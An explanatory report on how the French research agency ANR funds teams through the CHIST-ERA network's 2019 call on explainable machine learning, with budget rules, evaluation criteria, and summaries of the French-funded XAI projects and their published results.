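# The French National Research Agency (ANR) and the CHIST-ERA calls on explainable machine learning

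## What is CHIST-ERA, and how does the ANR fund French teams through it?

The Agence nationale de la recherche (ANR) is the French public agency that funds research projects through competitive calls. Outside experts rank the proposals, and the agency funds those near the top. France set up the ANR in 2005 and a year later made it a public administrative body under the research minister, according to the *Rapport d'évaluation de l'ANR* (2025) by Hcéres, the national council that evaluates research bodies. For 2024, the ANR reported 2,093 new projects, 1,713 of them from a general call open to every discipline, and an overall success rate of 24.2%. In December 2025, the ANR (2025) announced a contract with the State that confirms its funding role until 2030.

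The ANR also joins networks in which agencies from several countries run a call together. One of these, CHIST-ERA, is a group of national and regional research funders, mostly European, that supports long-term research in information and communication technologies (ICT). *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, a progress report in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research grants, states that CHIST-ERA's purpose is to overcome the fragmentation of this research along national lines. Without a joint call, a French and a Polish laboratory that wanted to work together would each have to apply to its own country's funder, on different dates and before different panels, and one refusal could end the project.

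### The network and its yearly cycle

CHIST-ERA began in 2009 with 9 funders in 9 countries. By 2019 it had 29 funders in 25 countries, according to *AI in CHIST-ERA Call 2019* (Girerd, 2019), a presentation by the ANR official who then coordinated the network. Three successive EU grants, CHIST-ERA I to III, supported the calls from 2010 to 2018. CHIST-ERA IV started in December 2019 with three more calls planned. The grant's CORDIS entry now lists six calls, and the 2025 call also ran under the grant.

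In most years the network opens one call on two new topics. The funders choose the topics at a workshop with their scientific advisory board, then invite researchers to an open conference to settle what each topic should cover, and then publish the call. A typical call funds 10 to 15 projects across both topics, at about €1 million each, and about 18% of proposals have won funding over the years, according to Girerd's figures.

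The 2019 call, on explainable machine learning and on computing for environmental sustainability, shows how long the process takes. The funders had already picked both topics when they invited researchers to a conference in Tallinn from 11 to 13 June 2019. ANR's *Participate in the CHIST-ERA 2019 call definition conference* (2019) explains that participants could help define the themes, look for partners and attend a session on how to apply. Some future applicants therefore helped shape the call they later answered. The call opened on 2 December 2019, according to ERA-LEARN's *CHIST-ERA Call 2019*, and the first projects could start a year later, about eighteen months after the conference.

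### Who pays whom

A CHIST-ERA project starts as a single proposal from a consortium of research teams. CHIST-ERA's *Call 2019 for Research Proposals* required at least three independent partners requesting funding in three different countries. One researcher, the coordinator, submits a short proposal for the consortium and, if that is selected, a full one. An international panel of experts for each topic ranks the proposals. The Call Steering Committee, on which all the participating funders sit, then recommends a list of projects for funding.

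The partners go through the steps up to this point together, but each funder pays only its own teams. The committee's list goes to the national and regional funders, and each partner then signs a grant agreement with the funder it named in the proposal, sometimes after a further administrative application. A project with five partners therefore has five grant agreements, plus a consortium agreement that the partners sign no later than three months after the start. In the slides, Girerd describes the principle as "no funding across borders" and "no common pot". The ANR pays the French teams, the Swiss National Science Foundation pays the Swiss ones, and neither adds money for the other's teams. All national regulations therefore apply to applicants, as the ANR told French researchers in the previous round in its *9th Call of the CHIST-ERA ERA-NET* (2018).

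The European Union adds money through a scheme called ERA-NET Cofund, under which a group of agencies must run one joint call. The Commission reimburses 33% of that call's costs, according to ERA-LEARN (2018), an information service on European research partnerships. The agencies may hold more calls under the same grant, but ERA-LEARN's *ERA-NET Cofund under Horizon 2020* says these receive no EU co-funding. In CHIST-ERA IV, the co-funded call was the 2019 one.

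The grant number is 857925. TACR, the Czech technology agency and a member of the network, lists the grant's estimated cost as €20,229,477 and the requested EU contribution as €6,000,000. The contribution is just under 30% of the total, slightly less than the standard rate would give. CORDIS lists a coordinator in Paris and 28 other participants, all of them funding bodies. A French team in a CHIST-ERA project signs with the ANR and has no contract with the Commission for that work, even in the co-funded call.

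### The ANR's three jobs

The ANR coordinates the CHIST-ERA network, helps run its calls, and funds French partners. These roles are easy to confuse because the agency's name appears at every stage.

As coordinator, the ANR leads the group of funders that holds the EU grant. A steering committee makes the decisions on each call, so the coordinator role does not give the ANR the power to choose projects. Under CHIST-ERA's memorandum for its 2025 call, every funder has one representative on the committee. The other agencies also do some of the common work. For that call, the ANR told French teams to send their progress reports to the Italian research ministry, which monitors the projects for the whole network.

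The ANR also hosts the call secretariat jointly with Spain's state research agency, the AEI. The secretariat checks that proposals meet the general rules, organises the panel's meetings and tells coordinators the outcome. All consortia, including those with no French member, apply through the ANR's online platform.

The ANR spends its research budget only in its third role, and only on French partners. For Call 2019 it set aside €2 million, twice as much as any other funder on the list, and expected to support 8 to 10 projects. It also set a ceiling of €350,000 per project, which still applied in 2025. If every team asked for the maximum, €2 million would cover only five projects, so to support 8 to 10 the average French share had to be between €200,000 and €250,000.

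### A budget of one million euros

To keep consortia balanced, Call 2019 limited partners from any one country to a combined 60% of the total funding requested, and any single partner to 40%. Each funder's own ceiling also applied. For a consortium requesting €1 million, the two limits would be €600,000 and €400,000. The average request in earlier calls was €0.9 to €1 million, according to CORDIS.

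| Partner | First draft | French share cut | Polish partner added |
|---|---|---|---|
| French laboratory A | €300,000 | €230,000 | €230,000 |
| French laboratory B | €150,000 | €120,000 | €120,000 |
| Spanish university | €150,000 | €150,000 | €150,000 |
| Swiss university | €400,000 | €400,000 | €400,000 |
| Polish institute | none | none | €100,000 |
| **Total** | **€1,000,000** | **€900,000** | **€1,000,000** |
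| French share | 45% | 39% | 35% |
| Largest single partner | 40% | 44% | 40% |
| Result | Over the ANR ceiling | Swiss partner over 40% | Passes |

The first draft meets both percentage limits. France is at 45%, well under 60%, and the Swiss university is exactly at the 40% limit. But the two French laboratories are requesting a total of €450,000, and they have to cut €100,000 because the ANR's ceiling applies to the whole project, not to each team.

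That cut lowers the total to €900,000, so the unchanged Swiss request is now 44% of it, which is too large a share. The consortium can trim the Swiss budget to about €333,000 or bring in another partner, as in the last column. Poland's funder had listed no upper limit, so a Polish institute can ask for the €100,000 needed.

For French teams, the ANR's ceiling is usually the limit that matters. The 60% rule is stricter only when the whole project is smaller than about €583,000. The 40% rule can limit a lone French partner in any project below €875,000. Some projects are that small, since Girerd gives the usual range as €0.8 to €1 million.

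### When one funder runs out

Even if the panel likes the corrected proposal and ranks it fifth, the Spanish agency may not have enough money left for it. The agency listed €660,000 for all of Call 2019 and a maximum of €150,000 per project. If the four higher-ranked projects each have a Spanish partner receiving the maximum, €60,000 is left for the fifth project, which needs €150,000.

Under the funders' procedures for the 2025 call, the steering committee works down the panel's ranking from the top. If a funder has too little money for a project, the committee first asks whether that funder can raise its budget. If not, it considers reducing the request to that funder, and the funders note that a cut of up to 10% is usually manageable. Here a 10% cut saves €15,000, which leaves the project €75,000 short. Unless the Spanish agency finds the rest, the project goes unfunded, and the French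 laboratories receive no grant even if the ANR could pay for it.

The committee may stop there or continue down the list. If it continues, a project ranked sixth or seventh with no Spanish partner can be selected even though the fifth is not. Among tied projects, it prefers the choice that uses the most money overall, tries to give every funder at least one project, and favours projects with partners from a list of mostly central and eastern European countries whose participation the network wants to increase. Call 2019 had the same tie-break rules. Under that call, a partner might in rare cases have to apply to a different funder than the one first chosen, but this helps only where a second funder can support that partner.

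The main reason for this design is that it makes joining cheap. Estonia and Lithuania each entered Call 2019 with €100,000, enough for one project, and neither had to worry that its money would go to a French or British laboratory. It seems unlikely that 29 funders would have joined a shared fund on the same terms. The teams also benefit, because they go through a single scientific evaluation and then get a contract under rules their own administration already knows.

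The drawback is that a project depends on every one of its funders, and its members work under rules written for different purposes. In Call 2019, a Czech partner had to show that the project counted as applied research, while a Flemish partner in the same consortium would have drawn on a scheme for basic research. One ineligible partner could put the whole consortium at risk, and applicants were instructed in the call text to remove any doubt about eligibility beforehand. Problems can also arise after the grants are signed, for example if one funder agrees to an extension and another does not. In their 2025 procedures, the funders acknowledge that parallel funding can hinder "the capacity of the consortium to collaborate". Their remedy, which only helps projects already under way, is to have the coordinator submit any change request on behalf of all the partners, so that the funders can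 agree on one answer.

### Black boxes and explanations

The first topic of Call 2019 was explainable AI (XAI), meaning methods that let people understand why an AI system gave a particular output. This is difficult when the system is a black-box model. For example, a bank might train a neural network on past loans and use it to score new applicants. The network turns each application into a long series of numbers and combines them in ways that predict defaults well. An engineer can print out all the numbers and still not find a reason that an applicant would recognise. CHIST-ERA's *Call 2019 Draft Topics*, the flyer for the Tallinn conference, states that in most cases even the researchers cannot explain how and why such a system made a certain prediction.

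An interpretable model avoids this by being simple enough to read. The bank could instead use a short set of rules, such as refusing a loan when monthly repayments would exceed a third of income. Anyone can understand such a rule and dispute it. Interpretable models can also be larger. ANR's *Graph Neural Networks for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the summary of a project from this call, proposes to break up one large, densely connected network into many simpler units, each with a precise task.

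A post-hoc explanation leaves the black box unchanged. After training, a second procedure examines the model from outside, for example by changing the applicant's income, then age, then existing debts, and recording how far the score moves each time. The bank can then tell the applicant that debts mattered most. Another project summary, ANR's *Intelligent Sharing of Explanation Experience by users for users* (2021), counts both interpretable models and post-hoc algorithms as "explanation strategies", and stresses that a patient, a clinician and an auditor need different ones. Because a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model, it can sound sensible and still misdescribe what the model did. The short set of rules avoids this weakness because it is its own explanation. The call text leaned towards building in explanation from the start, including during data collection, but it also asked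 for methods that work on existing systems, so projects could take either route.

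## How did the 2019 call choose its projects, and which French teams were paid?

When the call opened in December 2019, its topic on explainable machine learning was much broader than in the draft. Girerd's slides from that July still gave the draft's aim of making learning algorithms explainable to reduce vulnerability and add transparency. CHIST-ERA based the final text on the discussions in Tallinn and gave people as much attention as algorithms. The text starts from public trust in AI, and applicants had to consider designing their projects with end users, policymakers and companies.

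### What the XAI topic asked for

Building in explanation from the start meant beginning with the data, and the first outcome on CHIST-ERA's list was explainability that helps to find and remove bias in data collection. For example, if a bank's staff used to turn down loan applicants from one district, a network trained on their decisions will probably do the same. A post-hoc explanation will at best show that the address counted against the applicant. To learn why, someone has to look at how the bank collected its records.

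Different people need different explanations, so applicants also had to consider what level of explanation is appropriate for whom, legally and ethically as well as technically.

The hardest request was probably for ways to measure whether an explanation works. CHIST-ERA wanted objective benchmarks, and wanted projects to test explanations at both the technical and the human level. For the bank, a technical test might remove the debts identified as decisive in the explanation and check whether the score changes. A human test might check whether loan officers catch more of the model's mistakes when they can read the explanation. An explanation can pass one test and fail the other. CHIST-ERA suggested measuring gains in transparency, trust and usability, but trust is a risky measure because a persuasive explanation of a faulty model will also raise it.

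### The right to an explanation

CHIST-ERA also gave a legal reason for the topic. It thought people would probably gain a "right to an explanation" for decisions that affect them. The team behind iSee, one of the projects selected, wrote in its summary for the ANR that such a right "is now an EU regulation", probably meaning the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. CHIST-ERA's more cautious wording was closer to the law of the time. The GDPR's preamble mentions an explanation of the decision reached, but a preamble is not binding by itself. The articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved", and lawyers have argued over how much that covers.

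Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people an explicit right to ask an organisation that used an AI system to explain what part the system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, but only for decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Credit scoring is on the list, so a borrower who was refused a loan could invoke the right. But the article does not require the bank to show how its network computed the score, which was the subject of much of the research under this topic.

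The Act as adopted set 2 August 2026 as its general date of application. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, and Article 86 depends on those rules to define which systems it covers.

### Two stages and a panel of experts

Consortia had until 14 February 2020 to submit a short proposal of at most 10 pages. Those that passed this stage submitted a full proposal, typically of 25 to 35 pages, by 2 July. According to ERA-LEARN, the evaluation ended on 31 October. At both stages, the panel explained its assessment of each proposal in a consensus report that the applicants could read. External reviewers took part only in the second stage.

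ANR's *Comité d'évaluation scientifique* (2020) lists the XAI panel's chair, Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad of the University of Washington, its vice-chair, Brigitte Krenn of the Austrian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and 20 members. Most were academics at European universities. Three worked for companies (Apple, Orange and O2 Czech Republic), and the Orange researcher was the only member based in France. At least two members came from institutions with teams in selected XAI projects (Nova University of Lisbon and the Polish Academy of Sciences). Some overlap is hard to avoid with 22 experts in a fairly small field. CHIST-ERA left conflicts of interest to the Call Steering Committee.

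The panel marked proposals out of 5 on each criterion. Each criterion had a weight and a threshold, the minimum mark a proposal needed. The table applies these weights and thresholds to an invented proposal for explaining loan scores to applicants, assuming that the panel adds up the weighted marks and gives the same marks at both stages.

| Criterion | Weight | Threshold | Invented mark | Short proposal | Full proposal |
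|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the topic | 1 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 | not marked |
| Scientific and technological quality | 2 | 3.5 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Implementation | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | | | | **23.5 out of 30** | **19 out of 25** |

This proposal only just passes. Losing half a mark for impact would lower its total by only one point, but would eliminate it because an impact score of 3 is below the threshold. Relevance had the highest threshold and one of the lowest weights, so it served mainly to exclude proposals rather than to rank them. A machine-learning project with explanation added as an afterthought might get 3.5 for relevance and full marks for everything else. It would fail even though its total of 28.5 would be five points higher than the loan project's.

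Some proposals passed every threshold but went unfunded because the money ran out well before the end of the panel's ranking. When marking quality, experts looked for more than incremental progress, and they counted high risk as a merit if the method was plausible and flexible enough to cope with it. For implementation, they checked the work plan, the justification for the budget and whether the partners complemented each other.

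### From 162 proposals to 18 projects

Across both topics, consortia submitted 162 short proposals, of which 79 advanced to full proposals and 18 won funding, according to ERA-LEARN. The success rate was 11%, compared with an average of 18% for earlier CHIST-ERA calls.

The first stage may have let through more proposals than planned. Under the call's rules, the steering committee was to invite the best short proposals up to about three times the available budget, or about €48 million. *International Cooperation*, from Portugal's research funder FCT, gives the total budget of each of six selected projects, which average about €810,000. At that average, the 79 full proposals would have cost €64 million, four times the available budget. Six projects are a small sample, though, and the unsuccessful consortia may have asked for less. At the same average, the 18 winners would have cost €14.6 million,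 close to the €16 million available.

Poland's National Science Centre, NCN (2020), gave a different count of selected projects, 17, when it announced the results on 26 November 2020. A late addition would explain the difference, but neither the funder nor the database mentions one.

ERA-LEARN does not split its figures by topic. Funders and universities name at least ten projects on XAI: eight with French partners, SAI (listed by NCN), and a project led from Rome (described in Sapienza's *MUCCA*). They also name at least four on environmental computing. If the call funded 18 projects in total, between 10 and 14 were therefore on XAI. These sources do not give the number of XAI proposals, so the topic's success rate is unknown.

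### The French teams and their grants

On 12 February 2021 the ANR's president, Thierry Damerval, signed a list of nine selected projects with French partners. The list made funding conditional on administrative and financial checks, mainly of whether the aid complied with European rules. Eight of the nine projects were on XAI, so French teams took part in more than half of the projects on that topic.

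The grants in the table, which are for the French shares only, come from the project summaries on the ANR's website.

| Project | French beneficiary | Consortium coordinator | Duration | ANR grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANTIDOTE | Université Côte d'Azur (I3S laboratory) | Elena Cabrio | 36 months | €358,851 |
| CIMPLE | EURECOM | Raphaël Troncy | 36 months | €296,842 |
| GraphNEx | Laboratoire de biologie et modélisation de la cellule (LBMC) | Andrea Cavallaro | 36 months | €291,088 |
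| XAIface | EURECOM | Jean-Luc Dugelay | 36 months | €253,662 |
| INFORM | Laboratoire de traitement de l'information médicale (LaTIM) | Panagiotis Papadimitroulas | 36 months | €253,187 |
| iSee | BT France | Belén Díaz Agudo | 36 months | €202,198 |
| XPM | Digital systems centre (IMTLD) | Sławomir Nowaczyk | 24 months | €136,744 |
| CausalXRL | Probably Inria (Scool group) | Aditya Gilra | not found | not found |
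| **Total of the seven known grants** | | | | **€1,792,572** |

The ninth project, SEC-OREA, belonged to the environmental topic. Brotcorne's *Supporting Energy Communities* lists a grant of €161,492 over 36 months to Inria, the French national institute for computer science, for work on local energy communities.

Researchers in France coordinated three of the eight XAI projects: ANTIDOTE, CIMPLE and XAIface. All three coordinators worked in Sophia Antipolis, a technology park near Nice, where the I3S laboratory and the engineering school EURECOM are based. Their projects received €909,355, just over half of the known XAI funding. EURECOM received €550,504 of this through two grants, one for Troncy in CIMPLE (*Countering Creative Information Manipulation with Explainable AI*) and one for Dugelay in XAIface (*Measuring and Improving Explainability for AI-based Face Recognition*). The rules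 allowed this because each project had its own funding ceiling.

Two of the other beneficiaries were laboratories outside mainstream computer science, in cell biology and medical data. Sayed-Mouchaweh's *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* reports the smallest grant, which went to the only project that ran for 24 months. That team received slightly more per month than BT France.

BT France was the only company among the known beneficiaries. The ANR labels it a small or medium-sized enterprise, although it is a subsidiary of the British telecoms group BT. In this call, the ANR paid industrial partners, but the British funder, UKRI, did not. Whether this influenced BT's choice to take part through its French subsidiary is not documented.

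### Coordinators and countries

The ANR's project summaries can be misleading about who led a project. The GraphNEx page lists Jean-Michel Arbona of the French laboratory under "Project coordination", but the agency's list of selected projects gives Andrea Cavallaro as coordinator of the consortium. The iSee, XPM and SEC-OREA pages also show the French partner in that field. ANR's *Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks for Radiomics*, however, names the actual coordinator of INFORM, who worked for a Greek company. Counting coordinators from these pages would give seven projects led from France, including SEC-OREA, when the real number is three.

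The list of selected projects gives "CH", the code for Switzerland, as one of the countries in CIMPLE, but it should have given "CZ", for the Czech Republic. Troncy's summary includes the University of Economics in Prague and no Swiss partner, and FCT also lists the Czech Republic.

### The missing grant

These sources give an amount for every French share except CausalXRL's. Basu credits the ANR for a CausalXRL grant (ANR-21-CHR4-0007) in the acknowledgements of *Dynamical-VAE-based Hindsight to Learn the Causal Dynamics of Factored-POMDPs* (Han, Basu, Mangan and colleagues, 2024). Riccardo Della Vecchia, another researcher paid by the project, and his co-authors on *AdaStop* (2023) all thank the Scool research group. Basu is a member of Scool, a machine-learning group at Inria's centre in Lille. Inria is therefore the likely beneficiary, although the acknowledgements do not show which institution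 signed the agreement.

### How the grants compare with the plan

Partners in the same project could receive very different amounts. FCT gave the Portuguese teams in ANTIDOTE, CIMPLE, XAIface and XPM between €87,021 and €90,000 each, under its limit of €100,000. The French team in XPM received about one and a half times as much as its Portuguese partner, and the one in ANTIDOTE about four times as much. The French shares of FCT's project totals ranged from 23% in XPM to 37% in ANTIDOTE, below the 60% limit for one country.

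Cabrio, in *ArgumeNtaTIon-Driven explainable artificial intelligence fOr digiTal mEdicine*, reports a grant of €358,851 for ANTIDOTE, which is €8,851 above the ANR's ceiling. Neither the call text nor Cabrio's summary explains the excess, but the reason may be in the separate annex on the ANR's website that contains the detailed French rules.

The ANR funded nine projects across both topics, within the 8 to 10 it had expected. The eight known grants, including SEC-OREA's, total €1,954,064, an average of about €244,000. That leaves less than €46,000 of the planned €2 million for the ninth project, CausalXRL. Even a grant as small as XPM's would have brought the total to €2.09 million, and an average one to about €2.2 million, so the ANR very probably committed somewhat more than it had planned.

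## What did the projects with French partners do and find?

The eight XAI projects all began in 2021, and their teams had different ideas of what an explanation should be. For the ANTIDOTE team, an explanation was a doctor's argument for a diagnosis, for the XAIface team a heat map over a photograph, and for the CausalXRL team a diagram of causes and effects. The clearest results come from ANTIDOTE and CausalXRL, in papers that acknowledge their ANR grants. Both teams tested software against known answers but did not test explanations on people, although the call had asked for both. For several other projects, the main source is the summary on the ANR's website. The applicants wrote these summaries before starting work, so they describe plans rather than findings.

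### ANTIDOTE: the argument behind a diagnosis

A network that reads a clinical case and picks a diagnosis gives a doctor no reasoning to challenge. Cabrio and the other partners proposed to supply evidence for the answer, reasons for rejecting the alternatives, and a dialogue in which the user could ask for more. They also wanted to study how a network's internal states relate to the justification for its output.

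The team took medical arguments from doctors' comments on Spain's licensing exam for resident doctors. Each question has a short clinical case and several possible answers, and every year volunteer doctors publish comments on why one answer is right and the others are wrong. The project's CasiMedicos dataset contains 622 of these commented cases, in Spanish and in English, French and Italian translations.

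In *CasiMedicos-Arg*, Sviridova, Yeginbergen and colleagues (2024) marked up the arguments in 558 of the cases. Three of the six authors, including Cabrio, worked at Université Côte d'Azur. The annotators separated premises, which are facts observed in the patient, from claims, which are conclusions or general medical knowledge. They then recorded where one statement supports or attacks another. In one case, a doctor noted that the patient had normal reflexes and still felt vibration but no longer felt pain or heat. These premises support the claim that the patient has a syringomyelic lesion, a kind of damage inside the spinal cord.

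The dataset contains 5,021 claims and 2,313 premises, with 2,431 support relations and 1,106 attacks. Most of the premises are in the case descriptions. The doctors' explanations contain 3,003 claims but only 470 premises, fewer than one per explanation on average, because the doctors often relied on general knowledge or did not repeat the patient's details. A system trained to imitate these explanations might learn to sound like a doctor without citing the facts that justify the diagnosis.

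The team then fine-tuned six language models, training them further on examples of this task, to find the claims and premises automatically. The best, Mistral with 7 billion parameters, scored 83.3 out of 100 in English on F1, a measure that penalises both missed passages and false alarms. In French it scored 81.4 after training on French annotations, but only 70.6 after training on English alone, with large differences between runs.

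Sviridova and colleagues mention a 2024 system by Molinet and others that generates explanations by filling in templates with facts from a medical database, which makes the explanations easier to verify. But they call the evaluation of generated medical explanations "a crucial unsolved issue".

The Basque partner used the same exam cases to test whether the doctors' explanations contain knowledge that a model lacks. In *MedExpQA*, Alonso, Oronoz and Agerri (2024) gave four language models the questions with different kinds of help. The paper acknowledges Spain's grant for ANTIDOTE and has no French author, so it is a result of the consortium but not of the part the ANR funded. The table shows the fine-tuned Mistral's accuracy on 125 test cases in English.

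| Help given with the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 68.0% |
| 7 retrieved medical texts | 69.6% |
| Up to 32 retrieved medical texts | 75.2% |
| Doctor's comments on the wrong options only | 81.6% |
| Doctor's full explanation, with direct references to the answer masked | 88.0% |
| Doctor's full explanation | 94.4% |

The full explanation raised accuracy by 26 points. Some of that gain came from phrases that give the answer away, such as "this option is false", so the researchers had GPT-4 mask them. Most of the gain remained after masking. Some clues probably remained too, because the masking matched human judgement only fairly well in a check of 80 documents.

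Doctors' explanations are not available for new patients, so the realistic alternative is retrieval, in which software searches medical texts and adds the best matches to the question. Across all four models and four languages, retrieval lowered the average score after fine-tuning from 57.7% to 55.4% with 7 texts and to 54.4% with 32, although it seems to help in the table. At most five of 64 comparisons showed a statistically significant improvement, all in models without fine-tuning.

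In this experiment the model was given explanations written by doctors, whereas the call was about models explaining themselves to users. Alonso and colleagues scored only whether the model chose the right option, and left evaluating its own explanations to later work. About 5% of the doctors' comments do not explain the correct answer, and in one comment a psychiatry resident mostly complained that the question was too easy.

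The project seems to have moved away from its original interest in the inside of the network because of language models. In *HiTZ@Antidote* (2023), the Basque team already planned to have large language models generate arguments for and against each possible answer. Neither of the 2024 papers examined how a model's internal states relate to its justifications. The scores in both papers are dated because better models now exist, but researchers can still test those models on the annotated cases.

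### CIMPLE: why a post is misleading

Troncy and the partners in CIMPLE wanted to explain misinformation to the people who see it online. They argued that simply labelling a post true or false is ineffective, especially when the verdict comes from a black box. A post can mislead without containing an outright lie, and CIMPLE's *Goals* mentions leaving out key details, sensationalising, and promoting some content over other content. The team therefore planned to explain how someone had manipulated the information, using Covid-19 and climate change as its main cases.

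Its main tool was a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. Such a graph might link a post to the claim it repeats, the claim to a fact-checker's article, and the post to a persuasion technique such as an appeal to fear. A program can follow these links to show a reader why it flagged the post.

Troncy (2024) presented some of the results in *CIMPLE*, a talk in Liège that March. By then the graph combined fact-checks, claims and social media posts. The team also described misinformation by what it called factors, including political leaning, emotion, propaganda techniques and support for conspiracy theories. It had tried to identify spreaders of misinformation from the graph, but Troncy described this work as preliminary.

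The original goals had included combining language models with curated knowledge graphs, but generative AI had a larger role in the work described in the talk. The team was now using large language models to label misinformation. This presumably saves a lot of manual work, but it puts a black box back into the process. If the model wrongly labels a post as propaganda, a program that follows the links will give the reader a wrong reason, even if the explanation looks clear.

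CIMPLE also planned to measure how its explanations affected users' understanding and their attitude to manipulated information, but Troncy's summary of the talk does not report any such measurement. The project ended in June 2024, according to *CIMPLE*, the project record of the Austrian funder FFG. That November the team presented the graph, CimpleKG, at a conference in Baltimore. The paper, listed on the *CIMPLE* page of the Open University's Knowledge Media Institute, describes the graph in its title as "continuously updated".

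### Faces, tumours and genes

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers and compares the lists to decide whether two photographs show the same person. Dugelay and the XAIface partners wanted to know what influences that decision, including age, gender, ethnicity and image compression. They also planned legal guidelines and methods for reducing bias during training.

One result is S-RISE, a method that produces a saliency map, a picture highlighting the areas of an image that most affected the output. It adapts an older technique, RISE, which repeatedly covers random parts of an image and records how the output changes. In S-RISE, the output is the similarity between two faces. If the similarity usually drops when the eyes are covered, the map marks the eyes as important.

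*Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps* (2023) introduced S-RISE and proposed a way to score such maps numerically, so this was a technical test. The paper acknowledges Swiss funding for XAIface and is not direct evidence of what the ANR's grant achieved at EURECOM. The maps address only part of the project's question. A map can show that the eyes mattered without showing whether the system relied on their shape, on a pair of glasses or on a trait linked to ethnicity.

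*Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (2024) extended saliency maps beyond checking whether two photographs match. By 2026 researchers were also turning to vision-language models, which process images and text together. *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (2026) treats older explanation methods as important foundations, but warns that a convincing explanation unrelated to the actual decision could reduce trust. Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, names the opposite risk, over-reliance on a system's output.

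INFORM's applicants wanted saliency maps for cancer scans. They worked in radiomics, the practice of computing features such as a tumour's shape and texture from medical images to diagnose disease or predict how it will develop. Doctors know what those features mean, but a neural network finds its own features, which doctors may not understand. In their summary for the ANR, the applicants proposed to trace the network's features back to points in the scan and to the features doctors already use, and then to build models that combine both kinds of feature.

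Suitable scans are scarce, so the team also planned to train its networks on large numbers of simulated images. Explanations might then also reveal when a network has learned quirks of the simulation instead of signs of disease, for example if a map highlights an area far from the tumour. The LaTIM laboratory in Brest was the French partner, but the summary does not specify each partner's tasks. The applicants planned a preliminary evaluation with clinical collaborators on predicting outcomes in lung, cervical and rectal cancer. They did not mention testing whether doctors make better decisions with the explanations, and the summary was written before there were any results.

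GraphNEx's applicants proposed to keep the links in their network of small units sparse enough for a person to follow, which they hoped would make it depend less on explanations added afterwards. They planned to try this in protecting people's privacy in images, video and audio, and in genetics, which was closest to the work of the French partner, a cell biology laboratory in Lyon. They also planned to collect feedback from users through a game to ensure that the explanations made sense to people. As with INFORM, the summary for the ANR contains only plans.

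Explanations in the genetics application are hard to check because nobody has a complete list of the genes that a correct explanation should highlight. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026), a study from outside the project, tested four post-hoc methods on artificial networks. The researchers planted a signal in each network, so they knew the right answer. In the simplest case the signal was in a single node. In others, a central hub drove its neighbours, a whole pathway became more active, or activity grew step by step along a cascade.

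They then applied the same methods to a model trained on gene activity in breast cancer and checked whether the explanations clustered around known cancer genes. They did the study because, five years after GraphNEx began, it was still unclear whether explanations from post-hoc methods in this field reflect real biology or mainly the methods' own biases, the shape of the network or flaws in the model. For example, a gene might stand out simply because it has many links. To select candidate disease genes, the researchers combined the methods into a consensus ranking instead of relying on any one of them.

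### Explanations that people can act on

Sayed-Mouchaweh and the partners in XPM started from the needs of maintenance staff. If a system warns that a train part is wearing out, someone must still decide whether to stop the train, which part to replace and whether the repair can wait. The applicants argued that the alarms' accuracy matters much less than how operators respond.

They planned to try several forms of explanation, from charts and typical examples to logical arguments, on electric vehicles, metro trains, a steel plant and wind farms. In each case they intended to show that the right explanation helps people locate a fault, judge how serious it is and choose a repair plan. This is demanding because it requires evidence about the staff's decisions as well as the model's predictions. The summary was written too early to show whether XPM succeeded. Sayed-Mouchaweh and Lala Rajaoarisoa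 of the French team wrote the consortium's joint 2023 paper with 14 researchers from Sweden, Poland and Portugal.

*An Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Railway Predictive Maintenance using Data Streams* (2025) continues work on the subject with data from a Portuguese metro operator, though it is not necessarily a product of XPM.

The iSee team took up a problem that all these projects share: there are many ways to explain a model, and the person designing a system has to choose one. Its platform relies on case-based reasoning, which means solving a new problem by adapting the solution to a similar old one. *iSee* (2024) describes how it works:

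1. A designer describes the AI system and what its users need to understand.
2. The platform retrieves the most similar past cases and recommends the explanation strategies used in them.
3. If none fits well enough, the platform can combine parts of several strategies.
4. The designer revises the result until it meets the users' needs.
5. With the designer's consent, the platform stores an anonymised version as a new case.

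The team built the platform, but that alone does not show that its recommendations are better than a designer's choices. The applicants' summary for the ANR does not describe the tasks of BT France, the French partner.

The goal of the iSee platform is to satisfy its users. But satisfaction is as risky a measure as trust, because the platform could store a pleasing but wrong explanation as a success and recommend it to others. The applicants planned to record both objective and subjective experience, which might catch some of these errors.

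### CausalXRL: finding hidden causes

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Explaining why it chose an action requires knowing what the action would cause, and some of the causes may be invisible. The University of Vienna's page on the project *Causal eXplanations in Reinforcement Learning* lists Vienna, Sheffield and Inria as the partners, which makes it more likely that Inria received the missing ANR grant. The project ended in July 2024.

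Basu, the Inria researcher, wrote *Dynamical-VAE-based Hindsight to Learn the Causal Dynamics of Factored-POMDPs* with four colleagues from Sheffield and Amsterdam. They tested their method in a tiny artificial world with three quantities, each with a value from 0 to 3. The program receives only the first and third values. At every step, the first quantity is added to the second and the second to the third, and the totals wrap round so that 4 becomes 0. The program has to infer the hidden second value and work out which quantities affect which.

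Suppose the third quantity is 2 and the hidden one is 3, and the agent does nothing. The third becomes 5, which wraps round to 1. An observer who sees the 2 turn into a 1 can work out that the hidden value was 3. But in one version of the test, random noise shifts the visible values by one during a tenth of the steps. If noise turns the 1 into a 2, the same reasoning gives a hidden value of 0. The observer can correct this error by using the previous step. If the hidden value was 2 then and the first quantity was 1, the hidden value must now be 3.

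The researchers' method therefore combines past and future observations. It needs recorded data, because an agent in the middle of a task does not yet have the future observations. To draw the causal diagram, the program predicts each quantity with and without each possible cause, and adds an arrow from a cause to the quantity if leaving that cause out makes the prediction clearly worse. The table shows how often the program recovered the hidden value, averaged over three runs.

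| Observations used | Noise in the hidden value | Noise in the visible values |
|---|---|---|
| Past and present | 86.5% | 97.1% |
| Present and next step | 100% | 86.6% |
| Present and all later steps | 100% | 91.4% |
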